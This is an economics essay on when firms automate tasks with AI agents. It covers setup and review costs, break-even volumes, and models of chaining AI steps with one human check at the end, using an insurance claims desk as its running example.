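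Other evidence supports Trammell's link between doing and learning. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI gained less skill. The experiment does not show that firms will keep people on automatable tasks to preserve their skills, which Trammell's prediction about output requires. A firm may take the immediate saving and discover years later that its adjusters have become worse at judging claims. The same job could therefore show both effects, with the gain from focus coming before the loss of skill.

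Trammell and Gans also disagree about the value of better records. In the debugging example, a programmer might be slow because nobody has explained the code to her or because she has lost the habit of writing code. Good documentation would help in the first case, and Gans would then expect the job to split. Only practice would help in the second case.

Data on how firms regroup tasks are scarce. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* compares how people use ChatGPT with the work clients advertise on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of substitution, in which categories that were relatively common on ChatGPT lost share of Upwork postings and relatively uncommon ones gained share. Content writing lost share, while video and animation gained.

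Clients' postings that involve AI ask for slightly more tasks on average, whereas one might expect fewer if AI mainly removed tasks from jobs. They also more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI, and their fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. These findings fit Gans's idea that firms regroup the remaining tasks into new roles, but they are weak evidence about ordinary jobs, because work that a client can describe in an advertisement and send to a stranger is already easy to separate.

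### More code, few more releases

Software development offers a test of the claim that the remaining human tasks set the limit. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools spanned three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete whole assignments on their own.

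Commits (recorded sets of changes to the code) rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% with the first kind of agent added and by 180% with all three tools. The gains were much smaller at stages closer to the finished product. With all three tools, developers produced 17 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Even when an agent writes a complete pull request, a person has to review it before it becomes part of the project.

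Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula shows how strong this limit is. With equal weights for AI output A and human effort H, finished output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

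If A, H and Y all start at 1 and A rises to 2.8, as commits did, Y rises only to 1.24. Unlimited AI output would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, and the study's own model has several such stages in a row. With A at 2.8, doubling AI output adds about 1% to finished output, while 20% more human effort adds about 19%. A firm could get a similar increase in releases by hiring more reviewers or by having the same reviewers check each change less closely.

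The matching makes it likely that the tools caused much of the increase in coding. The researchers also found no difference in earlier trends between adopters and their matches, and ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI as a check. The evidence for the bottleneck is less direct, because the researchers infer the elasticity from the shrinking gains it is supposed to explain. Other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, a team that releases monthly can put more changes into each release without releasing more often, and some of the extra code may be worth little.

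The number of new apps grew on most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The researchers cannot tell whether the additional apps were poor or users did not find them. Their data leave out software that firms write for internal use, where review may work differently.

The study strongly suggests that automating one stage of production raises final output by much less than it raises the output of that stage. It does not show why reviewers might be slow. They might have to reconstruct what an agent did, have had less practice with the code, or have too few hours. The study also has only indirect measures of quality, such as app ratings and downloads, so it does not test whether people do their remaining tasks better once a machine has taken over the others.

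### Which steps come loose at the claims desk

At the insurer, recording the claim is the easiest step to separate from the adjuster's job. The information arrives in a few fixed fields, and an adjuster learns little about coverage from typing it in. But the insurer sees the minutes saved every day, while it counts the cost of a mistake, such as a wrong flood date, only if someone discovers it. It may therefore separate this step more readily than it should.

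Collecting the documents for an insurance claim is much like the document extraction in *Redrawing the AI Map*, and an agent can do most of it. But an adjuster who asks for the documents herself may notice that a claimant hesitates to send a repair bill, and the complete file will not show that hesitation. If such signs matter in only a few claims, the insurer could give the agent the ordinary requests and leave the suspicious ones to the adjuster, provided it can tell them apart early enough.

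For now, she still makes the coverage decision, because she often learns which clause of the policy matters only while reading the file, and someone has to be accountable for a refusal. Faster work on the other steps brings claims to her sooner but doesn't help her decide them, much as faster coding brings more pull requests to reviewers. She also still approves the letter, because sending it commits the insurer.

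Payment calculation is the disputed case. Doing some calculations herself may teach the adjuster how policy limits work, but giving them to the agent could free her time for harder coverage decisions. For most claims, the practical obstacle is the one Gans describes, since the agent needs to know which losses she has accepted and which limits apply. A form with fixed fields for this information would remove that obstacle, and designing it would cost about as much for a hundred claims a year as for a hundred thousand.

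## Setup costs and the automation of small tasks

The cost of designing such a form is a *setup cost*, which the firm pays once, before the agent can do the task. So are the costs of connecting the agent to the firm's software, writing its instructions and testing it on old cases. The *running cost* is what the firm pays each time the agent does the task, mostly for computing. An adjuster who already knows her job needs no setup, but every claim takes up her time. A firm may therefore give a common task to an agent and leave a rare one to a person, even if both are equally easy.

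### How often a task must recur

Suppose a task costs h each time a person does it. An agent does it for a, someone reviews the result for r, and setup costs F. Over N runs the person costs hN and the agent costs F + (a + r)N. The two are equal when

N = F / (h − a − r)

The denominator is the saving per run, and N is the break-even volume. At the claims desk, recording a claim costs $3 when a clerk does it. Suppose the agent does it for 10 cents and costs $1,900 to set up.

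| Review | Saving per claim | Claims needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.90 | 655 |
| One claim in ten, at $1 each | $2.80 | 679 |
| Every claim, at $1 each | $1.90 | 1,000 |
| Every claim, at $3 each | −$0.10 | No number is enough |

In the last row, checking a record costs as much as making one. The insurer loses 10 cents on every claim, so the loss grows with volume. It should keep the clerk unless it is willing to check less.

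A large task, such as a report on a disputed claim, might cost $60 to do by hand. With the same setup cost, running cost and $1 review, the agent breaks even after about 32 reports. Dropping the review lowers that break-even point by less than one report, compared with 345 claims for the small task.

This comparison assumes that a review costs the same for both tasks, but a long report takes longer to check than a date. If review always cost a third as much as the human work, it would raise the break-even volume by about half for tasks of any size. Review raises the break-even volume more for small tasks only because part of the review takes the same time whatever the task's size. To check a single date, the clerk still has to open the claim and find the claimant's form. Most office work probably has a similar minimum, so firms have the most reason to skip the check, or to check several steps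 at once, when the steps are smallest.

The formula leaves out errors that nobody catches, so the figure of 655 makes the unreviewed agent look cheaper than it is. The size of the gap depends on the losses a check would have prevented.

The runs also have to happen before the setup goes out of date. If the insurer replaces its claims software after a year, the agent has to record its 1,000 claims within that year. Upkeep raises the number of claims needed. If the setup lasts two years and keeping the instructions current costs $500 a year, the insurer has to recover $2,900, which takes 1,526 reviewed claims.

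### What the computer vision studies found

The most detailed estimates of setup costs come from computer vision, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) call the break-even point the *minimum viable scale*, the amount of work at which the AI system's average cost equals that of human labour. They identified 420 visual tasks in a US government database of occupations and asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of a system with that accuracy and compared it with the pay the system would replace.

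The study's example is a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. At $48,000 a year each, that time is worth about $14,000 a year. By the study's estimate, engineering a system to do the checks would cost $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance. Over the system's assumed five-year life, with later costs discounted at 5% a year, this comes to about $2.9 million. A bakery would need roughly 220 bakers to recover that cost, before paying for data and computing.

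Across the economy, firms would find it worth automating tasks that make up 23% of the pay for visual work. Changing the cost assumptions one at a time never raised the share above 33%. When the study assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached only 49%. Many tasks occupy a few people in a small firm for a small part of their day, and for some of these even a $1,000 system would cost too much.

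These figures are out of date, because models have since become far cheaper and more general. The engineering costs also came from a single case study, which was of forecasting, not images. The lasting result is that visual work is spread so thinly that the cost of a system has to fall many times over before the share worth automating rises by much.

Svanberg and colleagues treated automation as all or nothing. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let a firm choose how accurate its system should be and leave the rest of the work to people. The last few points of accuracy are the most expensive, so a firm may do best to stop short of them. To work out how much labour a less accurate system saves, the model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

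share of labour saved = (uncertainty before AI − uncertainty after AI) / (uncertainty before AI − uncertainty the firm accepts)

Suppose a photograph shows one of eight equally likely kinds of damage, and the firm wants to know for certain which one. Finding out takes three yes-or-no questions. If the AI system narrows the eight kinds down to two, only one question remains, so the system has saved two thirds of the labour.

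Li and colleagues trained vision models in 80 different settings to see how accuracy depends on data, training time and model size. With little training, a model that sorts images into two categories could replace about 80% of the labour, but one that sorts them into 500 categories could replace only 35%. More training and a larger model raised these shares to 91% and 75%. Combining the results with a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations, they estimated that firms acting alone would automate 10.8% of the relevant pay, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation.

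The formula probably overstates the benefit of partially automating small tasks. It assumes human time is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, which fits laboratory experiments on how fast people choose between options. But a worker choosing between two kinds of damage still has to open the photograph and look at it, just as she would if there were eight.

### Why one study finds 23% and the other 11%

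The study that gives the firm more options finds less automation, most likely because the two studies count savings differently. On its own, the option to buy a cheaper, less accurate system should lead a firm to automate more, if anything.

Suppose a firm spends $4 million on labour for a visual task over the life of a system that costs $2.9 million. Svanberg and colleagues conclude that the firm should automate, because the labour costs more than the system, and they count the full $4 million as automated. Li and colleagues first ask how much of the task is visual, since a driver inspecting a truck, for example, also listens to the engine. If half the task is visual, the system can save at most $2 million, which is less than its price, so the firm does not buy it and none of the labour counts as automated. If the labour instead costs $10 million, the firm may buy the system, but only the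 visual half, $5 million, enters the calculation. If the system replaces 80% of that visual labour, $4 million counts as automated.

The two percentages therefore have different bases, and fewer tasks cover their setup costs in the later study. The studies also use wage data from different years and different estimates of training costs, so the different bases may not explain the whole gap. Neither study includes the cost of having a person check the output of a fully automated task, which would lower both figures.

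Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, ask how much scale matters compared with everything else that makes AI better suited to one task than another. An earlier summary on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's listing of talks, separates two sources of AI's comparative advantage. One is the familiar difference in what an additional unit of work costs. The other is whether a firm has enough of the task to justify the fixed cost. The 2026 version attributes about 63% of the variation between tasks to scale. It also projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will use computer vision by 2035, since large firms reach the break-even volume first. (That 23% is a share of firms and has no connection with the earlier 23% of pay.)

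The 63% comes from a model fitted to American data for 2023, and an earlier draft of *AI and Scale* put the share at roughly three quarters. Li and Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, worked on all three studies, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams. Still, whatever the exact share, scale matters in any economy where fixed costs are sizeable and most firms are small.

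### Sharing the setup among many firms

A small bakery could rent an inspection system that a supplier has built for a thousand bakeries. In Svanberg and colleagues' model, the share of pay for visual tasks that is worth automating rises from 23% to 88% if one system does each task for the whole country. Li and colleagues find a larger jump, from 10.8% to 96.7%, when firms share a system only within their own narrow industry, and to 99.6% when the whole economy shares it.

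In the later study, sharing also changes the kind of automation. Full automation accounts for 2.4% of the relevant pay when firms act alone and 95.8% when they share a single national system. When thousands of users split the cost of the last few points of accuracy, those points become worth paying for, and the person who handled the remaining cases is no longer needed. Spreading setup costs therefore extends AI to more tasks and also replaces people in tasks where AI previously assisted them.

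Both sets of figures are upper limits because they are calculated as if one system suited every user. Svanberg and colleagues point out that software that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images. Firms may also refuse to share the data a supplier needs, and someone has to persuade each of them to buy. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers call adapting a general model to a particular use "the last mile", and they expect it to slow automation.

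### If all an agent needs is a prompt

General-purpose agents seem to avoid the last-mile problem, because millions of customers share the cost of training one company's model and an adjuster can describe the task in a few sentences. Most users no longer pay to train a model for each task, an expense included in the vision studies. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems, reports that 70% prompt off-the-shelf models instead of training their own.

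If the claims desk could set up its agent for $19 instead of $1,900, it would break even after ten reviewed claims instead of 1,000. If each review cost $3, it would still never break even. With no setup cost, volume no longer matters, and the agent is cheaper whenever a + r is less than h. Running costs are usually low, so the outcome then depends almost entirely on what the firm spends on review. Cheap setup therefore makes agents affordable for rare tasks, but not for tasks that take as long to check as to do.

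A case at the vehicle maker Volvo shows how far setup costs have fallen. In *Build or Adopt?*, Khoee, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared Volvo's own agent for testing dashboard touchscreens with two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and OpenCode. They gave the agents the same tools and compared them on the same models. On 66 tasks taken from Volvo's tests, each agent succeeded in 55% to 61% of runs. Switching to a general-purpose agent would cut the engineering work from half of one person's time to a tenth. But each test would cost 2.6 to 10.7 times as much to run, largely because these agents resend their growing history to the model at every turn. For a set of tests that runs every night, the total monthly cost would still be 3% to 66% lower.

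A general-purpose agent would therefore remove four fifths of the engineering work, but Volvo would still have to write the instructions, describe the tools clearly enough for the agent to choose between them, and keep the connections to its devices working. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building those tools, since both kinds of agent used ones that Volvo already had. The engineering savings are the same each month however many tests Volvo runs, while the extra running cost grows with every test. General-purpose agents therefore have their greatest advantage at low volumes, and a firm with enough tests would do better with its own agent.

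Giving an agent permission to act is another part of setup that a better model does not remove. An agent that drafts a letter from pasted text needs no access to the insurer's systems, but one that records claims needs permission to change the insurer's files. Someone must decide which files it can change, set up its account and make sure it cannot also issue payments.

The agent also needs information that may exist only in people's heads. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) compared how much text business customers gave its Claude models with how much they got back. Across tasks, 1% more input went with 0.38% more output, so doubling the input went with about 30% more output. The report suggests that access to information may limit the use of AI for complex tasks more than the models' abilities do. The correlation alone cannot show this, because some tasks have long inputs and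 short answers. But the suggestion fits the claims desk, where an agent can apply the senior adjuster's rule about water damage only once it has been written down.

Firms differ most in how much they spend on testing. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products. A quarter had no explicit criteria for judging their agents, 70% left testing to developers as a side task, and 63% had little confidence that a new model improved their product. Testing is only partly a one-time cost. At Volvo, one update made the agent misjudge whether media was playing, so tests that had passed before began to fail. A firm that skips testing appears to have a lower setup cost, but it will find some of the errors later, when the agent is in use. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% of practitioners relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, which moves part of the expense from setup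 to review.

### Where review costs more than the agent

*From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the consulting firm Cognizant in which seven agents read a company's software and write down the business rules hidden in it. Computing costs about 7 cents for each piece of software, called a service, while an hour of human review costs $58, more than 800 times as much. Before the first run, the team had to configure the system, connect it to the company's code and documents, and train staff. The paper gives the setup time as three weeks in one passage and about three months in another.

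Review nevertheless takes little time compared with the task itself. The paper estimates in one passage that people would need 117 hours per service, at a cost of about $6,800, and its totals for the whole project imply far more. These estimates come from a formula rather than from timing people, and Cognizant is assessing its own system. But even if they are several times too high, an hour of review hardly affects the decision to automate. It is less certain how well a reviewer can check the work in an hour, since the agents extracted an average of 115 rules per service, which leaves about half a minute for each.

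*ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of software work by agents, gives the example of a simple programming task that gets ten minutes of review from someone who costs $30 an hour. Computing makes up 38 cents of the $6.93 total, or about 5.5%. In a second example, with a complex task and little supervision, computing's share is about 23%. The inputs are assumptions, so the examples illustrate the arithmetic but aren't evidence of what firms pay. In the first example, a manager who wanted to cut costs would look first at review, because halving the review time would save about $2.50, while halving the price of the model would save 19 cents.

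Setup also costs less after a firm's first task, because later tasks can reuse some of the work. Suppose $1,500 of the insurer's $1,900 went on connecting the agent to the claims system and settling its permissions, and $400 on instructions and tests for recording claims. A second task in the same system needs only its own instructions and tests. If those also cost $400 and each run saves the same $1.90, the task breaks even after 211 runs instead of 1,000. Firms may therefore leave small tasks unautomated until a larger one justifies the cost of the connection, and then automate them quickly. Each task still needs its own review, so the pressure to drop the review grows as agents take on smaller tasks.

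### Small tasks that nobody approved

An employee can also avoid most of the setup cost by using an agent without asking for an official project. Suppose about 200 claims a year include a repair bill in a foreign currency, and converting each bill takes the adjuster three minutes, worth $3. An official project that cost $1,900 to set up and $1 per bill to review would take five years to pay for itself, so the insurer never starts one. Instead, the adjuster spends ten minutes, worth $10, writing a prompt for an agent she already uses at home. If the agent costs 10 cents a bill, she recovers the $10 by the sixth bill if she spends a minute reading each result, or by the fourth if she doesn't read them.

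Such use is hard to count because it leaves no budget, test report or contract behind, and employees may have reasons to keep quiet about it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* offers some indirect support. The Copilot users it studied had their employers' permission, but they changed only the habits they could change alone. Small private tasks don't require a colleague's cooperation, and a worker with a general-purpose agent can hand them over without anyone's help.

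The step is supervised as long as the adjuster reads each conversion before she uses it, whether or not her manager knows about the agent. Once she stops reading them, the step is unsupervised, and the insurer is less likely to find out than it would be with an approved agent, because it has no log to check or sample to audit. The manager who reads the closed file sees a figure that the adjuster entered under her own name, and has no reason to suspect that she never looked at it.

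A ban would leave the adjuster's incentive in place. The insurer could instead make approval less expensive, for example by approving one agent for all tasks that only read files and return text to the person who asked. If describing and registering a new task of that kind then cost $50, the savings from automating the currency conversions, after review costs, would cover that amount after 27 bills. The insurer would also at least have a record of which figures came from an agent.

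## Why AI steps run together with one check at the end

A firm can spend less on review by having a person check several steps at once, as the adjuster does when she looks only at the finished file. Demirer and colleagues build their model of automation on this saving, and use the model to explain why agents tend to do adjacent steps in a single run and why a firm may stop checking a step that the agent does badly.

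### One review for the whole chain

All the steps of an AI chain except the last are *interior steps*. Their output goes straight to the next AI step, so they are unsupervised. If the person who checks the last step rejects the result, the agent does the whole chain again. An attempt succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so the expected human time, which was t/q for a single step, becomes

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

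Here t is the time a person needs to brief the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. Adding a step to the chain makes each attempt more likely to fail, so the person has to repeat the review more often, but each attempt still needs only one review.

Suppose claims arrive as handwritten letters. The adjuster can record one by hand in 8 minutes. The agent records 70% of them correctly, and each attempt takes 6 minutes of the adjuster's time if she checks the record. The agent also collects the documents and succeeds 90% of the time. The adjuster spends 10 minutes on each attempt at the file.

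| Plan | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|
| She records the claim, then checks the agent's file | 8 + 10/0.9 = 19.1 |
| She checks the agent's record, then its file | 6/0.7 + 10/0.9 = 19.7 |
| The agent does both steps and she checks only the file | 10/(0.7 × 0.9) = 15.9 |

On its own, the recording step takes the adjuster 8 minutes and the agent 8.6. But the plan that takes the least time overall gives that step to the agent without a separate check, because chaining adds 4.8 minutes of repeated reviews, less than the 8 minutes the adjuster would spend recording the claim herself.

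In general, a step of this kind should join the chain if

t(1 − q) / (q × Q) < h

where h is the time the step takes by hand, q is the AI's chance of success at it, and Q is the chance that the rest of the chain succeeds. The time it would take to check the step itself appears nowhere in this condition. With the numbers above, the agent must record at least 75% of claims correctly before it is worth using with a check on the record. It needs to get only 58% right before it is worth using without one. Between those two figures, the check is what makes the agent too expensive.

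Peyman Shahidi, one of the model's authors, gives Burnham the same reason in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*. Removing repeated checks saves people time, which can outweigh somewhat worse work on individual steps.

### A hard step between two others

A step can join a chain even when it is too unreliable to be worth chaining with the step after it. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

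| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, expensive | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2, hard for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3, easy for AI | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm chose the better worker for each step separately, a person would do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Chaining only steps 2 and 3 would increase the total, but chaining all three takes just 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The time-consuming first step is a good candidate for AI because the AI rarely fails at it, but the firm can avoid checking that step separately only by letting the AI continue through the hard second step.

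To find the cheapest plan, a firm can't settle each step on its own, because the right choice for one depends on its neighbours. It could compare every possible plan, but there are 13 plans for three steps, 89 for five and about 166 million for twenty. Demirer and colleagues use dynamic programming, a method that solves a long problem by solving shorter versions of it first and reusing the answers. Let C(k) be the lowest cost of doing the first k steps, with C(0) = 0. Then C(k) is the smaller of two amounts:

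C(k − 1) + hₖ

the lowest value, over all j < k, of C(j) + tₖ / (qⱼ₊₁ × … × qₖ)

In the first case, a person does step k by hand. In the second, step k ends a chain that began just after step j, and a chain of one step is simply an AI step with a check. Whatever the firm does from there on, it has already worked out the best way to do the steps before. In the three-step example the calculation goes like this:

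| Steps covered | Options | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By hand 25; AI with a check 26.3 | 25 |
| 1–2 | Step 2 by hand 31; AI with a check on step 2 alone 36.7; chain of 1–2 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 1–3 | Step 3 by hand 20.3; AI with a check on step 3 alone 16.7; chain of 2–3 39.8; chain of 1–3 15.6 | 15.6 |

Three steps need nine sums, and twenty need only 230. If the firm also chooses where one job ends and the next begins, it has to track each worker's skill and time as well, and the method then gives an approximation as close as the firm likes.

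In the second-best plan in the last row, a person checks the hard step before the AI goes on to the easy one. This plan takes 16.7 units of time, which is 1.1 units, or about 7%, more than the best plan. The check would show someone the output of a step at which the AI fails seven times in ten, but the firm drops it because the model includes only time.

With everything else in the example unchanged, a person does the hard step by hand if the AI succeeds at it less than 12% of the time. Between 12% and 22%, the AI does the step and a person checks it. Above 22%, nobody checks it. Shahidi is right when he tells Burnham that one very hard step can undermine a whole chain, but "very hard" can mean that the AI fails at the step almost nine times in ten.

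The example illustrates a general result. However much better a person is at a step, there are neighbouring steps that would make it cheapest to give that step to AI. Once AI does the step, making the AI more reliable at it or at the steps next to it never returns it to a person. Demirer and colleagues prove this for a step and its two neighbours while the rest of the workflow stays the same, so a larger reorganisation could still change the answer. The result also doesn't cover whether anyone checks the step.

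### How far apart the checks end up

One of the paper's proofs uses a workflow of many identical steps. A single AI attempt takes 1 unit of human time, doing a step by hand takes 1.41, and the AI succeeds at each step about 71% of the time. The firm does best to chain the steps three at a time. Repeating the calculation for better AI gives a clear pattern:

| AI's success at each step | Best chain length | Attempts that succeed |
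|---|---|---|
| 71% | 3 steps | 35% |
| 90% | 9 or 10 steps | 35–39% |
| 99% | 99 or 100 steps | 37% |

The best number of steps to chain together before a check is roughly 1 divided by the AI's error rate per step. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the firm runs about ten times as many steps between checks. The share of chains that fail hardly changes, because the firm uses the extra reliability to make them longer. A reviewer who checks one step in three with the weakest AI in the table checks one in a hundred with the strongest, and still rejects almost two thirds of what she checks.

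Few managers would put up with that many rejections. They are acceptable in the model because the AI's work costs nothing, as if the firm paid a flat subscription. Demirer and colleagues correctly note that a charge for each use would leave the forces in the model unchanged, but it would shorten the chains. If each AI step cost 1% as much as a review, the best length when each step is 99% reliable would fall from about 100 steps to about 62. Failing less often would also matter more if a customer were waiting for an answer.

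### Scattered and clustered steps

Long chains are possible only where the steps AI does well are next to each other. *Fragmentation* is the extent to which those steps are scattered through the workflow. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows made of the same four steps. Two of the steps are hard for AI and have the same numbers as the hard step above. The other two are easier. Each takes 8 units by hand and 6 per AI attempt, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time.

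If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI. An easy step on its own takes 6/0.7 = 8.6 units with AI and 8 by hand, and chaining it with a hard step takes even more. The whole workflow therefore takes 28 units. If the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both in a chain that takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand. The workflow then takes 24.2 units, and AI does half the steps. Counting the steps AI can do would not reveal this difference, because the count is the same for both workflows.

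In Burnham's article, Shahidi gives the example of teaching. A lecturer and a tutor do similar things, but the lecturer prepares material in advance, so several steps that suit AI can run together. A tutor goes back and forth with the student, and each reply from the student interrupts the sequence.

To measure fragmentation, Demirer and colleagues first set the time for one AI attempt to 1 for every step. They then imagine a prophet who knows which steps the AI would get right at the first try. The prophet puts each unbroken run of successful steps into one chain and pays for one check, unless doing the run by hand is cheaper. She handles every other step separately, by hand or with AI, whichever costs less. The *fragmentation index* is the average cost of this plan over all the ways in which the AI might succeed or fail. If every step takes at least 1 unit by hand, it equals

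Σ (1 − qᵢ) × min(hᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ − Σ qᵢ₋₁qᵢ

The first sum is the cost of the steps that fail. The other two together give the number of runs, since a run begins at each success that does not directly follow another. Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It is largest when reliable steps are next to each other, and the larger it is, the lower the index.

Take two steps at which the AI succeeds 90% of the time and two at which it succeeds 20% of the time, each needing 2 units by hand:

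| Order | Fragmentation index | Cost of the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, hard, easy, hard | 5.08 | 6.22 |
| Easy, easy, hard, hard | 4.59 | 5.23 |

The index approximates the cost of the cheapest plan, so a workflow with a high index is expensive even if the firm uses AI as well as it can. Demirer and colleagues prove that the index is at most 1.25 times that cost. They also prove that it is at least a quarter of the cost if every step takes at least 1 unit by hand, and at least an eighth otherwise. One of their examples reaches the upper limit exactly. For workflows that meet the condition, none of their examples reaches the lower limit of a quarter, and in one the index is about a third below the true cost, so that limit may be too cautious. Even so, a small difference in the index between two unrelated workflows may mean nothing. The index is more informative for comparing different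 orders of the same steps, as in the table.

The proof also gives a rule that a firm could follow without any optimisation. The firm keeps adding steps to a chain as long as the whole chain has at least a 50% chance of success, then checks the output and starts a new chain. If each step is 99% reliable, the firm checks after every 68 steps.

### When a better model removes a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a point where a person examines work before it goes further. A step that a person does by hand is also a checkpoint, because she has to look at what the AI has produced so far to continue. Improvements in AI can remove checkpoints suddenly, as Demirer and colleagues show with the hard and easy steps of the three-step example. They describe the AI's quality by a number α between 0 and 1. The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α¹¹, so the hard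 step is much more sensitive to quality.

| Plan | Time | Cheapest when α is |
|---|---|---|
| A person does both steps | 14 | below 0.50 |
| A person does the hard step and checks the AI on the easy one | 6 + 4/α | 0.50 to about 0.92 |
| The AI does both, with one check at the end | 4/α¹² | above about 0.92 |

Suppose a new model raises α from 0.92 to 0.93. The AI's success rate rises from 92% to 93% at the easy step and from 40% to 45% at the hard one. The hard step, which comes first, now moves directly from the person into the chain as an interior step, without a stage in which the AI does it and a person checks the result. If the hard step were considered separately, the AI would beat the person at it only once α reached about 0.95, and by then the chain is far cheaper than separate checks.

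The firm gets little warning of this change from its total time, because the two plans take equally long at the threshold. Moving α from 0.92 to 0.93 lowers the total from 10.3 to 9.6 units. But the return to further improvement jumps. Just below the threshold, raising α by 0.01 saves about 0.05 units of time. Just above it, the same gain saves more than 1 unit, because the AI's reliability at both steps now affects every attempt. Demirer and colleagues connect this with the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings little at first and much more once firms have reorganised around it. A firm that has crossed the threshold has a strong reason to keep upgrading its AI and less reason to put the person back.

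In a longer workflow, giving one more step to the AI can remove several checkpoints. Imagine five steps, with a hard one in the middle that takes a person 2 units. The AI succeeds at each of the other four 95% of the time, and each attempt takes 1 unit, whether it covers one step or several in a row. If the person does the middle step, she looks at the work three times: after the first two steps, during the middle one, and after the last two. That takes 4.2 units on average, including retries. Once the AI succeeds at the middle step more than 29% of the time, having it run all five steps takes less, and she looks only once, at the end.

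An insurer could go through such a change without deciding anything about supervision. It would install a slightly better AI model, notice that the adjuster no longer needed to do a certain step, and reassign her time. Near the threshold, however, leaving the hard step to her adds little to the cost, about 0.7 units, or 8%, at α = 0.93. Under the cost model, a firm has no reason to pay even that, because errors that reach a customer are not counted as a loss.

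### Changing the order and size of steps

These results depend on several simplifications, some of which make long chains look better than they are. The model also assumes that the steps and their order never change. Real firms can rearrange their work, and in Burnham's article Shahidi advises them to redesign workflows to suit AI. At the claims desk, the agent can't calculate a final payment before the adjuster has decided on coverage, but it could calculate a provisional one as if the policy covered everything. Recording, collecting and calculating would then be consecutive and could form one chain. Being able to change the order therefore tends to make unsupervised runs longer than the model finds for the existing order. In this case, though, the agent would use the file before the adjuster had seen it, so a missing repair bill would already have lowered the figure by the time she looked.

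The size of a step is also partly a choice. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) starts from the idea that an agent makes fewer errors per step if it works through a task one piece at a time, with each piece as small as possible. If dividing a step in two raises the AI's chance of completing both halves, a firm can make a chain more reliable without a better model. The paper takes the definition of a step as given too, and calls finding the best division an open question.

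### When failures are connected

Multiplying the success rates assumes that steps fail independently, but an agent's errors often aren't independent. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models how each agent in a group transforms the errors it receives from the others. In that model, the damage to the final result depends on where an error enters and how the agents pass work along.

Even with this dependence, the product of the success rates is exact if each rate measures how often the AI gets a step right when all the earlier steps have gone well. Suppose a wrong policy number in the claim record leads the agent to collect the wrong documents. The attempt had already failed at the record, so the later errors don't lower the chance that a whole attempt is correct.

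The formula can be wrong if the firm measures each step separately on its usual mix of cases. In the claims example, the agent gets 70% of records and 90% of files right. If both kinds of failure come from illegible letters, every claim with a bad file might also have a bad record. The agent would then get both right for 70% of claims instead of 63%. If each new attempt had that same chance, the chain would take 14.3 minutes instead of 15.9. Shared causes of failure can therefore make chaining more attractive than the formula implies. So can an agent that catches its own earlier mistakes, for example by correcting the policy number when a hospital replies that it has no such patient.

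### Trying again

In the model, the person repeats the chain until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success. But if the agent fails because a letter is illegible, it will probably fail again.

Suppose the chain always succeeds with 63% of claims and never with the rest, and the adjuster does both steps by hand after one failed attempt. Recording a claim takes her 8 minutes and collecting the documents takes 20. The chain then averages 10 + 0.37 × 28, or 20.4 minutes per claim. If she instead records every claim by hand and lets the agent collect the documents, collecting them herself in the 10% of cases where it fails, the average is 8 + 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 20 minutes, so the chain is no longer faster.

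She could still save time with the chain if she saw at once which step had failed and redid only that one, but that may be difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. A reviewer who sees only the end of a chain would have to trace the symptoms back to the cause.

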